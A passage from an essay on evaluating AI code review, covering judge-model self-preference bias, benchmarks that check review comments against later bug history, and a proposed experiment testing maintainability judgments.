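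The researchers should also hide the models' names. Zhao and colleagues include self-enhancement, a judge's preference for its own output, among the biases they try to trigger with cues in the prompt. Their experiment measures how a judge reacts to what it is told about the answers, but a judge can also recognize its own family's habits in unlabeled code. Until someone measures how both effects change judgments of style, it is safer to use a judge from a family that wrote none of the code, as DevBench did.

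### Following the code after the verdict

Some benchmarks already use a project's later history to check reviews, though only for bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) starts from the issues in SWE-bench and traces each one to the pull request that introduced the fault. The reviewing agent sees that pull request, and the answer key contains a comment based on the later issue together with the patch that fixed it. The key therefore includes a problem that caused trouble, regardless of what the original reviewers thought.

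*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) does this on a larger scale, with 1,800 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and two large industrial ones. Its answer key separates bugs that people found before the merge from those they found afterwards. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the earlier bugs and 64.2% of the later ones within its top five comments. The later bugs had slipped past human review, so the second figure is strong evidence that a model's reading of the code can add to human review.

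These figures are much higher than the 15% to 31% in Kumar's experiment, but the two aren't directly comparable. The models differ, and Kumar's were given only the changed lines. Kumar also counted any issue people had flagged, while the newer benchmark counts only bugs that people had verified. Models may be better at finding bugs than at raising human reviewers' other concerns. The 64.2% catch rate also doesn't measure how many of the agent's other comments wasted developers' time. Some agents also relied on misleading descriptions of the pull requests.

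The same approach could settle part of the dispute about maintainability. Researchers would collect pairs of patches that do the same job, pass the same tests and are both acceptable to the maintainer. A judge model and several developers would predict which patch in each pair will be easier to maintain. The researchers would then put each patch into its own copy of the project, randomly assign other programmers to the copies, and ask them all to make the same changes. They would record how long the programmers took and how many faults they introduced. Giving everyone the same work would keep popular features from looking worse merely because people change them more often.

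Only the pairs on which the judge and the developers disagree can show whose opinion is the better guide. If they agree on 68% of 500 pairs, 160 pairs remain. If the code the judge preferred takes less time to change, the judge's choices reflect something the developers overlooked. If the code the developers preferred takes less time to change, their opinion should take precedence on questions of this kind. If there is no measurable difference, the project can follow its maintainer's taste without slowing later changes.

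The experiment is worth repeating with coding agents making the later changes. Long explanations or repeated code might slow down a person but not an agent, so which patch is easier to maintain could depend on whether a person or an agent maintains it.
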